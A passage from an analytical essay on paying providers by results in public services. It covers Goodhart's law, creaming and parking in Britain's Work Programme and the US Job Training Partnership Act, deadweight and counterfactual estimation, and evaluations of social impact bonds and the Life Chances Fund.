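Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure from people who use it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such a regularity may be real and not a coincidence. But it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a policy that relies on it can change those institutions.

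In the 1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more the number will come under "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Under Campbell's law, the payer loses a useful statistic, as under Goodhart's law, and the school or clinic also gets worse.

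*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In one, the measure and the goal only share a cause, so changing the measure does not change the goal. In another, people learn what the payer rewards and adapt to it. The Innovation Fund was exposed to both. DWP based its prices on evidence that young people who gained certain qualifications were much more likely to find lasting work. But those young people may also have been more organised or better supported at home, and a project cannot provide those advantages by entering someone for an exam.

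### Thresholds, caps and averages

The way payment is structured can distort effort even when the measure is sound. Gibbons notes that a worker who earns a bonus for passing a fixed target has no reason to continue once past it, and he cites studies that found such effects in sales quotas and executive bonuses. In the running example, a caseworker's visit in month eleven may secure $10,000, while a visit in month thirteen earns nothing, although eviction would be just as bad for the tenant in either month.

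Several smaller thresholds make payment less all-or-nothing. The Fair Chance Fund paid when a young person entered housing and again after three, six and twelve months there, though frequent moves restarted the count. For very disadvantaged people, Ronicle and Smith recommend going further, with payments for "distance travelled" or amounts that depend on where each person started. If a project were paid £50 for each percentage point of absence removed, the pupil who went from 40% to 15% would earn it £1,250 instead of nothing. But the project would then gain from making the starting figure look as bad as possible.

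Outcome definitions can also be too narrow. In the Youth Engagement Fund, each project had to say in advance how many people would reach each destination after 16, such as a level 3 course or a lasting job. Providers said that most of their young people went on to something worthwhile, but that projects could not claim for some of them because their destinations did not match the forecast. Ronicle and Smith suggest paying for any one of a list of good destinations.

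Payment caps also reduce or remove the reward for later outcomes. GO Lab's *Achieving Outcomes Life Chances Fund Final Report* notes that such contracts often limit the total payment. On the round-two card, a pupil who improved in attitude, attendance and behaviour and gained entry-level, level 1 and level 2 qualifications would bring in £8,700 at maximum prices. That leaves £3,000 under the cap, so a first job would earn £3,000 instead of the listed £3,500, and keeping the job for 26 weeks would earn nothing.

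A different approach is to pay for the result of a whole group. IDinsight, a research organisation, observes that DWP's rate card set prices only per participant. The Peterborough prison bond instead paid according to how often released men were reconvicted, compared with similar men elsewhere. With a group average, no individual has to reach a threshold, and every reconviction avoided counts, including those of the most frequent offenders. The group has to be fixed at the start, or the provider can improve the average by losing track of its worst cases.

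Averages are unreliable for small groups. Suppose 80% of people would keep their homes without help, and the contract pays if the provider reaches 85%. A provider that achieved nothing would still be paid by luck about one time in five if it had 50 clients, but almost never if it had 1,000. Paying on averages therefore favours large providers, and small charities may lose money in a bad year for reasons unrelated to their work. An average can also rise while some people in the group become worse off.

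### What strong incentives have done in public services

Strong incentives work well when the measure covers nearly the whole job. Gibbons cites a firm that fits car windscreens, whose output rose after it replaced salaries with pay per windscreen. He also cites Sears, the American retailer, which paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs and found that they had talked customers into unnecessary repairs. Helping a truanting teenager is more like car repair than fitting windscreens, because the payer cannot easily see whether the work was necessary or good.

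The Innovation Fund made all its payments depend on outcomes. Insite Research's evaluation, which draws on 204 interviews, found that providers, investors and intermediaries widely believed the projects had done better than ordinary contracts would have. But the projects shifted towards pupils still at school, who produced payments sooner and more reliably than young people who had left school and had no job. Projects without targets for jobs or further education offered very little help after school and had no systematic way of finding out what happened to participants afterwards.

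High prices for jobs did not remove the incentive to pursue easier outcomes. Suppose a project is paid £3,500 when a young person gets a job and £700 when their attitude improves. If the project has a one-in-ten chance of achieving the first and a four-in-five chance of achieving the second, it can expect £350 on average from the job and £560 from the attitude, and the attitude payment arrives much earlier.

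By September 2015, DWP had recorded 14,300 outcome payments for 13,700 people who started in round one, and 9,300 payments for 4,600 people who started in round two. That is roughly one payment per person in the first round and two in the second, which added prices for attitude and entry-level qualifications. The second round was also limited to 14- and 15-year-olds, so the new prices may not explain the whole difference.

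In the Youth Engagement Fund, projects claimed 23,175 outcomes for 8,039 young people. Almost half were for entry-level qualifications, attitude and behaviour, which would together be worth about £9.4 million at the listed prices. The outcomes closest to the fund's purpose, which were Level 3 qualifications, first jobs and jobs kept for 26 weeks, would be worth about £2.4 million. Some participants were too young to have reached these outcomes, and projects said that the deadline for claims came too early.

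*Evaluation of the Innovation Fund Pilot* (Salis and colleagues, 2018), written for DWP and summarised in the Cabinet Office's register of evaluations, compared participants with similar young people outside the programme. The programme increased participation in training and the number gaining a first level 1 qualification, which the fund paid for. But it reduced school or college attendance, paid work and higher-level qualifications, which the fund also paid for. Salis and colleagues still judged the programme value for money. This kind of matching can't allow for unrecorded differences, so if projects recruited teenagers whose problems did not show up in the data, the results would look worse than they were. Even so, more level 1 qualifications and less work is what we would expect if the qualification had been a sign of employability rather than a cause of it.

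Neither fund ran the same services under ordinary grants for comparison, so there is no way to tell from them what strong incentives added. Ronicle and Smith could not measure the Youth Engagement Fund's impact at all, because of problems with its data and changes in data-sharing rules. They found that the bonds sharpened the focus on results and helped providers adapt, but also led to cherry-picking and duplicated monitoring. Many of the problems had already appeared in the Innovation Fund. The Innovation Fund's investors were seen to choose what would help young people most, even when it was likely to reduce their return, which is some evidence against the bleakest reading of the theory.

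### Paying for flourishing

One response to narrow measures that leave out too much is to measure more of a person's life. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose "Flourishing Metrics" covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. These metrics combine people's own reports with indicators such as behaviour and the state of the community. They also propose "Return on Flourishing", which adapts return on investment to measure how much a policy or an AI system adds to flourishing beyond what would have happened anyway, relative to its resources, risks and opportunity costs. They want Return on Flourishing to guide decisions about AI, companies and whole economies, but say it should not be a universal reward function.

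An outcome credit tied to such a measure would need to turn it into one number, and the model provides a good reason to do so. If the public values homes and health equally and the index gives them equal weight, then *g* matches *f* and nothing is lost. A single number would also let a government compare a reading programme with a clinic, and let a provider work on whatever each person most needed instead of whatever had a price.

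But in the same model, a broader index can do worse than a narrow one. Suppose the index counts homes, health and a survey score that the provider can game, for example by asking the questions on a good day. The public values only the first two, so *f* = (1, 1, 0). If gaming moves the index twice as fast as real work does, *g* = (1, 1, 2). The best rate is then one-third, and the contract forgoes two-thirds of the attainable gain, while a contract that counted only homes would forgo half. Adding an item to the index helps only if the item is reasonably hard to fake. Many items in a well-being index are survey answers, which depend on whether a caseworker or an AI system is asking.

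A single number also lets gains in one part of life offset losses in another. Someone who scores 7 out of 10 in all six areas, then gains three points in finances and loses two in relationships, ends up with a higher average. A company paying for that average would look for the area that was cheapest to raise. Someone also has to decide how much weight each area gets, and no market price or treasury saving determines how much friendship is worth in units of income. Because well-being has many causes, one service will usually change it only slightly, which makes luck a larger part of any payment.

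Ruan and colleagues anticipate several of these objections and call for democratic decisions about what to include, independent validation, and protection against unacceptable losses in any one area or for any one group. A credit could apply that protection by paying nothing when any area falls below a floor. But the floor would itself be a threshold, so a provider would have reason to watch people just above it more closely than those far below.

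## Which people providers choose to serve

A provider can raise its count of outcomes without getting better at its work by changing whom it serves. Researchers who study welfare-to-work programmes call two versions of this creaming and parking. Creaming means taking on, or concentrating on, the people who are easiest to help. Parking means enrolling people and then neglecting them because helping them would cost too much or would probably fail.

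### Easy and hard cases

The 1,000 people in the running example include 750 easy cases and 250 hard ones. Suppose the service costs $6,000 for an easy case and $9,000 for a hard one, a more favorable assumption than the $20,000 used earlier.

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a home after a year, with the service | 90% | 50% |
| Chance without the service | 85% | 25% |
| What the service adds | 5 points | 25 points |
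| Expected payment at $10,000 per outcome | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Provider's expected gain or loss | +$3,000 | −$4,000 |

The provider makes money on the people its service helps least and loses money on those it helps most. The next table shows what it can earn from 1,000 people, assuming parking someone costs nothing.

| What the provider does | Paid outcomes | Additional outcomes | Provider's surplus |
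|---|---|---|---|
| Serves 750 easy and 250 hard cases | 800 | 100 | $1.25 million |
| Serves 1,000 easy cases | 900 | 50 | $3 million |
| Serves 750 easy cases and parks 250 hard ones | about 738 | about 38 | about $2.9 million |

A provider that creams therefore reports better results while doing half as much good. The company has no reason to object because it still spends $10 million in total, but the treasury receives $1 million instead of $2 million.

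Parking is profitable because a quarter of the hard cases find and keep a home on their own, so the provider earns an average of $2,500 for each one without doing any work. Neglecting easy cases is even more profitable. A provider that enrolled 1,000 of them and did nothing could expect 850 paid outcomes, more than the 800 an honest provider achieves with the mixed group. A provider that controls who enrols could therefore meet a contract's minimum of 800 outcomes without helping anyone.

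### Britain's Work Programme

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) designed the Work Programme partly to stop contractors from neglecting the people least likely to find work, as it had seen them do in earlier schemes. The programme began in June 2011, and by March 2014 DWP had referred 1.6 million people to it, most of them long-term unemployed. It paid its 18 main contractors chiefly by results, with one payment after a person had worked for three or six months and another for each further four weeks in work. DWP divided people at random between the two or three contractors in each area, so contractors could not choose whom to enrol, but they could still choose whom to help.

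To encourage contractors to help harder cases, DWP sorted people into nine payment groups, mainly by the benefit they claimed, and generally offered more for the harder groups. A contractor could earn up to £3,995 for a jobseeker aged 25 or over and up to £5,900 for a new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), the benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. It could earn up to £13,120 for an ESA claimant who had previously been on an older sickness benefit.

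Contractors still planned to spend less on people with health problems. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) compared contractors' later estimates for 20 contracts with their original bids. In the bids, they had planned to spend £1,360 on each new ESA claimant. They now expected to spend £630, which was 54% less. For each jobseeker in the largest group, they expected to spend £870.

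The auditors' figures suggest why. The maximum payment multiplied by the share of people who got a lasting job is roughly the most a contractor could expect to earn per person, excluding a small joining fee that DWP phased out.

| | Jobseekers aged 25 and over | New ESA claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payment | £3,995 | £5,900 |
| Job outcomes DWP expected | 39% | 22% |
| Most a contractor could expect per person | £1,558 | £1,298 |
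| Job outcomes among those who had finished | 27% | 11% |
| Most a contractor could expect per person | £1,079 | £649 |

The payment for ESA claimants was 48% higher than for jobseekers, but they were less than half as likely to get a job. Even on DWP's forecasts, a contractor would have earned less from them. Contractors made the same argument to the auditors, who recorded that DWP now accepted its 22% target had been too high.

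The cut may have had reasons other than parking. Contractors expected 57% less profit than when they bid, so they were cutting costs generally. From November 2012 DWP also sent them ESA claimants whom it did not expect to be ready for work for a year, and contractors said group sessions and less frequent contact suited these people better. The 11% success rate was close to the 12% the auditors estimated for an earlier programme, so ESA claimants may have done no worse than before. But DWP had aimed to narrow the gap between easy and hard cases, and the gap had not narrowed.

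DWP could not tell how much parking occurred. It had let contractors write their own minimum service standards and could not effectively monitor the 212 they wrote. Only four of the 18 contractors set different standards for different groups. A monthly check of 1,000 case files found that 46% of participants had had no contact with their contractor for two months. However, the sample included people who had already left the programme, and the analysis did not distinguish between payment groups. According to Public Finance's *PAC highlights Work Programme flaws*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee wanted DWP to publish what each provider spent on each group.

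Interviews with providers give more direct evidence. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, quote a subcontractor who described a traffic-light system for sorting clients. Staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week and "amber" clients at least once a fortnight, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. The subcontractor said people avoided the word parking, "but it's happening". DWP's own early evaluation also concluded that providers were creaming and parking despite the higher payments.

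### Why the payment groups failed

Each payment group also contained very different people. Carter and Whitworth used a large household survey to find people who would have fallen into the four groups that made up about 90% of referrals, and followed 528 of them for roughly a year. About 18% moved into work that lasted long enough to trigger a payment. A person's payment group was almost no help in predicting whether they would do so, because nearly all the variation was within the groups.

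Carter and Whitworth then built a statistical model to predict from personal characteristics who would find lasting work. About 37% of the tenth of people with the highest predicted chances did so, compared with less than 2% of the tenth with the lowest. They had only about 50 people in each tenth and tested the model on the same people they had used to build it, so it would probably be less accurate for new people. Even so, contractors who met their clients every week could presumably judge their chances at least as well as the model.

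The same problem would arise in the running example. If the government raised the price for hard cases to $18,000, the provider would break even on average, since half of them succeed and each costs $9,000 to serve. But suppose that half of the hard cases have a 70% chance of success and the other half have a 30% chance. The provider would expect to gain $3,600 on each 70% case and lose $3,600 on each 30% case, so it would cream within the group by favoring the likelier cases.

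Civil Society's *Creaming and parking are inevitable side effects of Work Programme, research suggests* reports that providers called the programme's payments a "blunt instrument". Some said that people labelled "harder to help" could be readier for work than people without the label. Chris Grayling, the employment minister at the time, had defended the payment groups as simple to administer and easy to understand, and accepted that people within each would vary. If providers mainly helped the people in each group who were most likely to find work, the others lost out and taxpayers overpaid, because DWP's price assumed an average member.

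### Selection under the US Job Training Partnership Act

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded training for poor Americans through more than 600 local centres. Unlike the Work Programme's contractors, JTPA centres had wide discretion over whom to admit. States gave extra money to centres that met targets, mostly for the share of trainees who had jobs when they left and for the wages they earned. A successful centre could add as much as 20% to 30% to its budget, but it had to spend the money on the programme, not on staff bonuses.

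One study cited in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) estimated that 61.6% of trainees would have found jobs if eligible people had enrolled at random, compared with the 70.7% who did. That gap overstates creaming, because much of the selection was not the centres' doing. People in steady low-paid jobs were eligible but rarely applied, and many of the least educated had never heard of the programme.

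Staff had the most influence over who enrolled after they had accepted applicants. At that stage Black applicants, people who had not finished high school, people from poorer families and those without recent work were less likely to enrol, which looks like creaming. But at the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured the applicants with the lowest expected earnings, although this hurt the centre's score. This was one centre among hundreds, but it shows that some staff will put need ahead of a modest bonus. An outcome credit of $10,000 per person would make it much more tempting to favour applicants with better prospects.

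### Choosing when people leave

JTPA centres could also choose when to count someone. Under an earlier federal programme, centres had kept some people on their books for two or three years after last contact, apparently to avoid reporting them as failures. The Department of Labor therefore told JTPA centres to remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres used those 90 days. On average, they signed off employed trainees as soon as training ended, and the rest on the day they found work or when the 90 days ran out. In a chapter of a 2011 book also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, without any more trainees having to find work.

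Centres ended the year with unemployed trainees still to sign off. A centre just above its target could delay signing them off until the next year. One far above or hopelessly below could sign them off at once without affecting that year's award. Centres tended to behave in this way, which is hard to explain as an effort to help trainees. The centres that did it most also produced the smallest gains in earnings, perhaps because timing the sign-offs took staff time away from training.

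In 1990 the department began to measure employment three months after people left. Courty and Marschke surveyed administrators at centres that had taken part in a national study, and nine of the 11 who answered this part said case managers had started monitoring people until the three months were up. Some centres offered childcare or transport, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on. All the administrators said contact stopped after the third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but the new measure mostly moved the date that mattered to the centres.

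### Does creaming do any harm?

Creaming could even be useful if the people who would do well anyway also gain most from a service, because a provider that picks them does more good with its budget. The running example assumes instead that hard cases gain five times as much, which may not be true of real services.

JTPA offers unusually good evidence because researchers at 16 centres randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to one that could not for 18 months. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) compares earnings at each point in the two groups' distributions, for example the median woman with training against the median woman without it. It treats the difference as the gain for a woman at that point, which is right only if training does not change how women rank by earnings.

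Women in the bottom fifth gained nothing, because they had no earnings with or without the programme. Women between the bottom fifth and the top tenth gained roughly the same amount, about $800 over 18 months. The results for men were similar but less clear. On these figures, a centre that skipped the bottom fifth gave up no earnings gains, and its choice among the rest made little difference.

Differences between other groups were mostly too uncertain to be useful, and the few clear ones conflicted. Women on welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women showed no clear gain, which suggests that creaming would have been wasteful. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained most over 18 months, which suggests the opposite. Heckman and colleagues conclude that creaming in JTPA had little effect on efficiency and that the case against it has to rest on fairness.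 JTPA's law included both aims, since it directed training to people who could benefit and were "most in need".

Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch welfare-to-work contracts as they moved from partial to full payment by results. They found creaming and other gaming, but little effect on the programmes' outcomes. Full payment by results appeared to get more of the readily employable people into jobs, but not into longer-lasting ones.

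This evidence weakens the claim that creaming always wastes help, but creaming can still raise the payer's bill. Suppose the service in the running example increased everyone's chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points. Serving any 1,000 people would then produce 100 additional outcomes. Choosing only easy cases would still bring the paid outcomes from 800 to 900 and the bill from $8 million to $9 million, so the public would pay $1 million more for the same number of additional outcomes among different people.

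The targets also failed to steer JTPA centres towards the people who gained most. Heckman and colleagues split the adults in the experiment into 43 overlapping groups, by characteristics such as age, schooling and centre, and tested whether groups that scored well on the official measures also gained more from the programme. The measures never explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains, and for women the relationship was usually negative. Having a job was a somewhat better guide for men. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), a survey of research, found that performance systems had induced creaming but had mostly failed to raise the average benefit to trainees.

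The JTPA experiment covered only people whom centres had already accepted, about a third of applicants at Corpus Christi, and it cannot show whether the targets made staff work harder. Because JTPA offered job training, its flat pattern of gains may not hold for housing, where a caseworker could help a person with no home and a serious illness much more than someone who needs a deposit.

### What better prices would need

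Higher rewards for hard cases can change whom providers take on. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, studied a large US training programme in which the reward for enrolling people from particular groups varied. When a group's reward rose, caseworkers enrolled more people from it, and these extra people performed worse than those they were already choosing. This reduced cream-skimming between groups, but caseworkers could still pick the people most likely to succeed within each group.

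One remedy is to group people more accurately when setting payments. Carter and Whitworth propose grouping them by their predicted chance of finding work instead of by benefit type, and paying providers most for those with the lowest chances. Three broad groups might be enough, with the total budget unchanged. Carter and Whitworth advise against setting a separate price for each person because individual predictions will often be wrong.

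Australia had been doing something similar since 2009. Job Services Australia used a statistical tool, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to place people in one of four streams with different payments. The programme also gave providers star ratings that took account of their clients and local area. According to Carter and Whitworth, successive reforms have had to deal with parking, people placed in the wrong stream and gaming by providers. They support the approach but do not expect it to solve the problem alone.

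One reason is that a predicted chance of success does not measure how much a service helps. In the running example, at a price of $18,000, the provider would break even by helping a hard case but make $4,500 on average by parking that person. Helping becomes as profitable as parking only at $36,000, which is the cost of the service divided by the 25 percentage points it adds to the chance of success. At that price, the provider would expect to make $9,000 on each hard case whether it helped or not.

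To set such prices, a government would need to know what the service costs for different kinds of people and how they would have fared without it. The government would also need to sort people using facts that providers cannot alter, because providers who assessed their own clients would gain by making them look harder to help.

The hardest part is knowing how people would have fared without the programme. The auditors recommended that DWP use control groups in future, which would provide this information. But the JTPA experiment took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million, and it still could not measure precisely how much most groups gained. Caseworkers' judgement is not a good substitute, since two studies cited by Heckman and colleagues found that caseworkers could not predict who would benefit from a programme.

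## How many of the paid outcomes would have happened anyway

In the running example, 800 of the provider's 1,000 people have homes at the end of the year, and the company claims $8 million of credit. At the chances of success used in the previous section, 700 of the 1,000 would have had a home by then without any help. The net effect is the gross count of 800 minus this counterfactual of 700, or 100 additional outcomes. Economists call the other 700 deadweight, meaning results that the public paid for but would have got anyway.

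The public therefore spends $8 million on 100 additional outcomes, or $80,000 each. In general, if a service raises the chance of success from *p₀* to *p₁* and the public pays *v* for each success, each additional success costs *v* × *p₁*/(*p₁* − *p₀*). Here that is $10,000 × 0.8/0.1. If officials chose $10,000 because keeping one person off the streets saves the public that much, the scheme costs $8 million and saves $1 million.

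The answer is very sensitive to the counterfactual:

| People who would have had a home anyway | Additional outcomes | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $20,000 |
| 600 | 200 | $40,000 |
| 700 | 100 | $80,000 |
| 780 | 20 | $400,000 |

The company files the same tax return in all four cases, and nothing in the tenancy records shows which row applies.

### Estimating what would have happened

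Nobody can observe how people who received a service would have fared without it, so evaluators have to estimate this. The low-cost methods usually make the service look best.

A before-and-after count follows the same people from one date to another. It costs little because the provider already holds the records, but it assumes that people would have stayed as they were without the service. People tend to enter a service when things are at their worst, and many would have recovered to some extent anyway. None of the 1,000 people in the example had a home when they enrolled, so a before-and-after count attributes all 800 outcomes to the service.

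England has piloted Housing First, which offers people with long histories of homelessness a permanent home with few or no conditions. According to Local Government Lawyer, the government's report called the changes after a year "very encouraging" but acknowledged that it could not formally attribute them to the scheme because there was no comparison group.

In a randomised trial, evaluators choose by lot which eligible people get the service, so those who get it and those who don't differ only by chance. Suppose 1,000 people get the service and 1,000 do not, and after a year 800 of the first group and 700 of the second have homes. Chance could easily move that difference by about four percentage points either way. So even with 2,000 people in the trial, the true number of additional outcomes probably lies anywhere between 62 and 138, and the cost of each between about $58,000 and $129,000.

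Smaller trials give less precise estimates. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, a trial needs about 290 people in each group, and for a rise from 70% to 75% it needs about 1,250. Some people also have to be refused a place by lottery, which is easiest to defend when there are too few places for everyone. Evaluators then have to track the people who were refused as well as those who were served. That can be expensive, as the seven-year Job Training Partnership Act experiment showed, but it costs much less if official records already include the result.

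Matching is the usual compromise. Evaluators look for people who missed the service for reasons such as living elsewhere or needing help in an earlier year, then use records to pick those who most resemble the participants. They can do this after the service has ended and without turning anybody away. But they need detailed records on people outside the scheme and, as with the Innovation Fund, cannot allow for differences that are not recorded, such as how determined participants were to change their lives.

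All three methods can miss displacement. If the provider's client moves into a flat that another homeless person would have rented, the client benefits but the number of homeless people in the city does not change. A trial would count this as a success, and count it twice if the person who lost the flat was in the comparison group.

### What evaluators found

Six schemes show how much depends on the comparison written into the contract.

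| Scheme | Source of the counterfactual | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterborough prison, England | Matched prisoners released elsewhere | 9% fewer reconvictions | Investors repaid, with about 3% a year |
| Rikers Island jail, New York | Earlier teenage inmates, adjusted for trends | No detectable effect | City paid nothing to investors |
| Preschool, Utah | A vocabulary test before the course | 109 of 110 children counted as successes | Investors received more than $260,000 |
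| Nurse-Family Partnership, South Carolina | Randomised trial of 5,670 women | No improvement in births | Nothing due for healthier births |
| Supportive housing, Denver | Randomised trial of 724 people | More time housed, fewer arrests | Investors received about $9.6 million on $8.6 million |
| Troubled Families, England (first phase) | None for payment; matched families in the evaluation | No consistent effect | Councils claimed for about 99% of the target |

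At Peterborough, the Ministry of Justice paid investors for reducing reconvictions relative to a comparison group, rather than for each man who stayed out of court. A charity-run service supported men after sentences of less than a year, and independent assessors matched them with similar men released from other prisons. The first group of about 1,000 had 8.4% fewer reconvictions than their matches, short of the 10% needed for an early payment. Across both groups the reduction was 9%, above the overall threshold of 7.5%. The assessors matched the men using criminal records, which contain little about housing or addiction, so part of the 9% could reflect differences between the prisons.

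South Carolina's contract was for a programme in which nurses visit low-income first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child is two. Margaret McConnell and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in *JAMA* in 2022 that 26.9% of the women offered visits had a poor birth outcome, such as a premature or underweight baby, compared with 26.1% of those not offered them. A contract that paid for every healthy birth, without comparing the two groups, would have paid for 73% of the women offered visits, although the other group did slightly better. These results cover only births, and the trial was also meant to follow later outcomes such as childhood injuries.

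Denver used both kinds of payment in a bond that financed apartments and intensive support for people who kept moving between the streets and jail. The city paid for jail days avoided relative to a comparison group, but it paid for the days participants spent housed without a comparison. Because there were too few apartments, the city used a lottery to decide who was offered one. The Urban Institute, which evaluated the bond, found that over three years people offered a place spent about 560 more days in housing than the others and had about 40% fewer arrests.

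Paying for gross outcomes did little harm in Denver because so few people in this group found homes by themselves. Three years contain 1,095 days, so for people offered a place, at least half of the days spent housed must have been additional. In the running example, only one in eight paid outcomes is additional. A gross count is close to the net effect when almost nobody would succeed unaided, but that is also when providers have the most reason to look for easier clients.

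In Utah, Goldman Sachs and another investor paid for preschool places, and the state repaid them for each child who avoided special education. The scheme gave children a vocabulary test at the start and assumed that all those with very low scores would otherwise have needed special education. Of 110 such four-year-olds in the first year, only one went on to special education in kindergarten, so the investors received payment for the other 109.

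*The New York Times* reported in 2015 that early-education researchers thought this baseline was far too high. They said that even well-funded preschools cut special education by at most half, and that most cut it by 10% to 20%. If only 22 of the 110 children had been heading for special education, the programme would have kept 21 of them out, and the investors would have received about five times what they were due. The children plainly needed help and did well, but we can't tell from that how they would have done without preschool.

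Britain's Troubled Families programme, which began in 2012, paid councils up to £4,000 for each family they "turned around". A family counted if, for example, its children went back to school and its crime and antisocial behaviour fell, or if an adult left benefits for lasting work. By May 2015 councils had claimed success for 116,654 families, about 99% of the target. The national evaluators, the consultancy Ecorys and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, compared families on the programme with similar families and found no consistent effect on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare.

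Councils' records were patchy and the follow-up lasted only 12 to 18 months, so the evaluators could have missed small or slow improvements. An official evaluation of the programme's second phase, published in 2019, was much more favourable, finding about a third fewer children in care than among matched families. The first phase's 99% success rate would have looked the same whether or not the programme worked, because families in crisis often recover anyway and councils could claim for those who did. The two schemes in the table whose payments did not depend on a comparison group, Utah's and Troubled Families, both had near-perfect success rates.

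### The Life Chances Fund

The Life Chances Fund was Britain's largest attempt to spread social impact bonds and find out whether they work. From 2016 to 2025, the £70 million fund topped up local payments with central government money for 29 projects in England, in areas including homelessness, addiction, children's services and unemployment. *Transforming Public Services* (Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi, February 2026) brings together the results. Councils and other agencies referred 130,345 people to the projects, 54,213 of them engaged, and 48,904 achieved at least one outcome. By September 2024 the fund and its local partners had paid £125.8 million, or about £2,570 for each person with an outcome.

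The success rate is 90% among people who engaged but 38% among everyone referred. Neither figure is a net effect, because both count successes regardless of their cause. Comparing people who engaged with the 58% who did not would not give the net effect either, because those who engaged may have been more willing or able to change.

"At least one outcome" could also be easy to achieve. Each project chose its own measures, and the ten most common types across the fund included recruitment to the programme, engagement with it, and completing a wellbeing assessment, which are outputs rather than outcomes. If a project's contract paid for recruitment, a person could count among the 48,904 by signing up. The 90% figure does not separate such people from those who found homes or jobs.

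Anastasiu and colleagues also compare each project's main outcome with the project's own target. The 18 finished projects achieved on average 87% of their best-case forecasts. Children's services projects, two of them finished and three still running, averaged 62%, while the only project for older people reached 207%. The 207% may mean that the project did remarkably well or that its forecast was far too cautious. A forecast is also not an estimate of what would have happened to people without help.

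The fund's final report, *Achieving outcomes* (2026), which the Department for Culture, Media and Sport published in March, has the same limit. It covers all 29 projects, but the Government Outcomes Lab, the Oxford University centre that evaluated the fund, describes the report's purpose as finding out how far projects achieved their intended outcomes and payments. A project could achieve 100% of both and still have no net effect.

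### Why evaluators could compare so few projects

The government had asked the evaluators to find out more than this, and they wanted to. They looked for projects with a similar service under ordinary funding, enough participants, detailed routine data, and partners willing to cooperate for years. Most projects lacked at least one of these. The fund had not set aside any places where the ordinary service would continue for comparison. Anastasiu and colleagues call the lack of suitable comparison data their most significant barrier.

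Many projects were too small for a trial. A trial would need 290 people in each group to detect a ten-point improvement reliably, but 12 of the 29 projects engaged fewer than 290 people in total, and three of those engaged 16 or fewer. The two largest engaged more than 12,000 each. Evaluators could not simply pool the small ones, because the projects served different people and measured different things, sometimes with ambiguous definitions.

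In the end, six projects took part in the detailed research. Five belonged to the Mental Health and Employment Partnership, which helps people with mental illness or learning disabilities into work. The evaluators could not estimate the partnership's impact because they could not get data from similar services funded by ordinary grants. That left the Kirklees Better Outcomes Partnership in West Yorkshire as the only one of the 29 projects with an impact estimate based on a comparison group. It supported adults at risk of homelessness, many of whom also had mental illness, addictions, or experience of domestic abuse or prison.

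Even there, the evaluators had barely enough data. In *Labour Market Evaluation Pilot Fund*, Patouna and De Gruyter asked five charities that had run the earlier service for their records, and two agreed. One sent 190 records without names, so the Department for Work and Pensions could not link them to tax and benefit data. The other sent 148 usable records. The evaluators also considered using 759 people who had been referred to the partnership but never took part. They decided against it, mainly because most of these people had milder housing needs than the participants.

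### What the Kirklees comparison measured

Patouna and De Gruyter studied 721 people who joined the partnership between July 2021 and March 2022. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's probability of being a participant rather than a member of the comparison group, based on age, sex, children, past benefits and month-by-month work history for the previous two years. They then compared each participant with the 100 people in the comparison group whose probabilities were closest, and left out 17 participants who had no close matches.

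Participants were 5 percentage points more likely than their matches to have a job at some time in the first year and 6 points more likely in the second. They were also 5 points more likely to work for six months in a row. But they worked only about five more days in the first year and six more over two years, and earned £518 more in the first year and £402 more in the second. None of these differences in days or earnings was statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that a few more people got some work, but often not much.

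The estimated gain in jobs depends on when the evaluators considered the new service fully under way. When they counted everyone who joined from March 2021 as a participant, the gains fell to 2.8 and 3.4 points, and neither was statistically significant. When they counted only those who joined from July 2022, the gain was 3.9 points in the one year they could follow. That was not significant either, though the group was small.

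The effect on housing support was steadier. For all three start dates, participants were 6 to 10 points more likely to go for long periods without the part of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, that helps with rent. This result is harder to interpret, because people can stop receiving help with rent for good or bad reasons, and in those years the government was moving claimants from an older housing benefit to the new one, though Patouna and De Gruyter checked that participants were not just returning to the older benefit.

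The pandemic makes this less certain. Participants joined after England had lifted its last Covid restrictions, while many of their matches had been looking for work before or during the lockdowns. The matching accounted for each person's history but not for the job market they faced afterwards, which probably made the partnership look better at getting people into work than it was.

The 90% for the whole fund and the 5 to 6 points for Kirklees measure different things. The 90% is the share of people who reached any paid milestone. The 5 to 6 points are the difference in one result, employment, between people on one version of a service and similar people on another. Everyone in the Kirklees comparison received some help, so the figure does not show the partnership's effect compared with no help, which could be a good deal larger.

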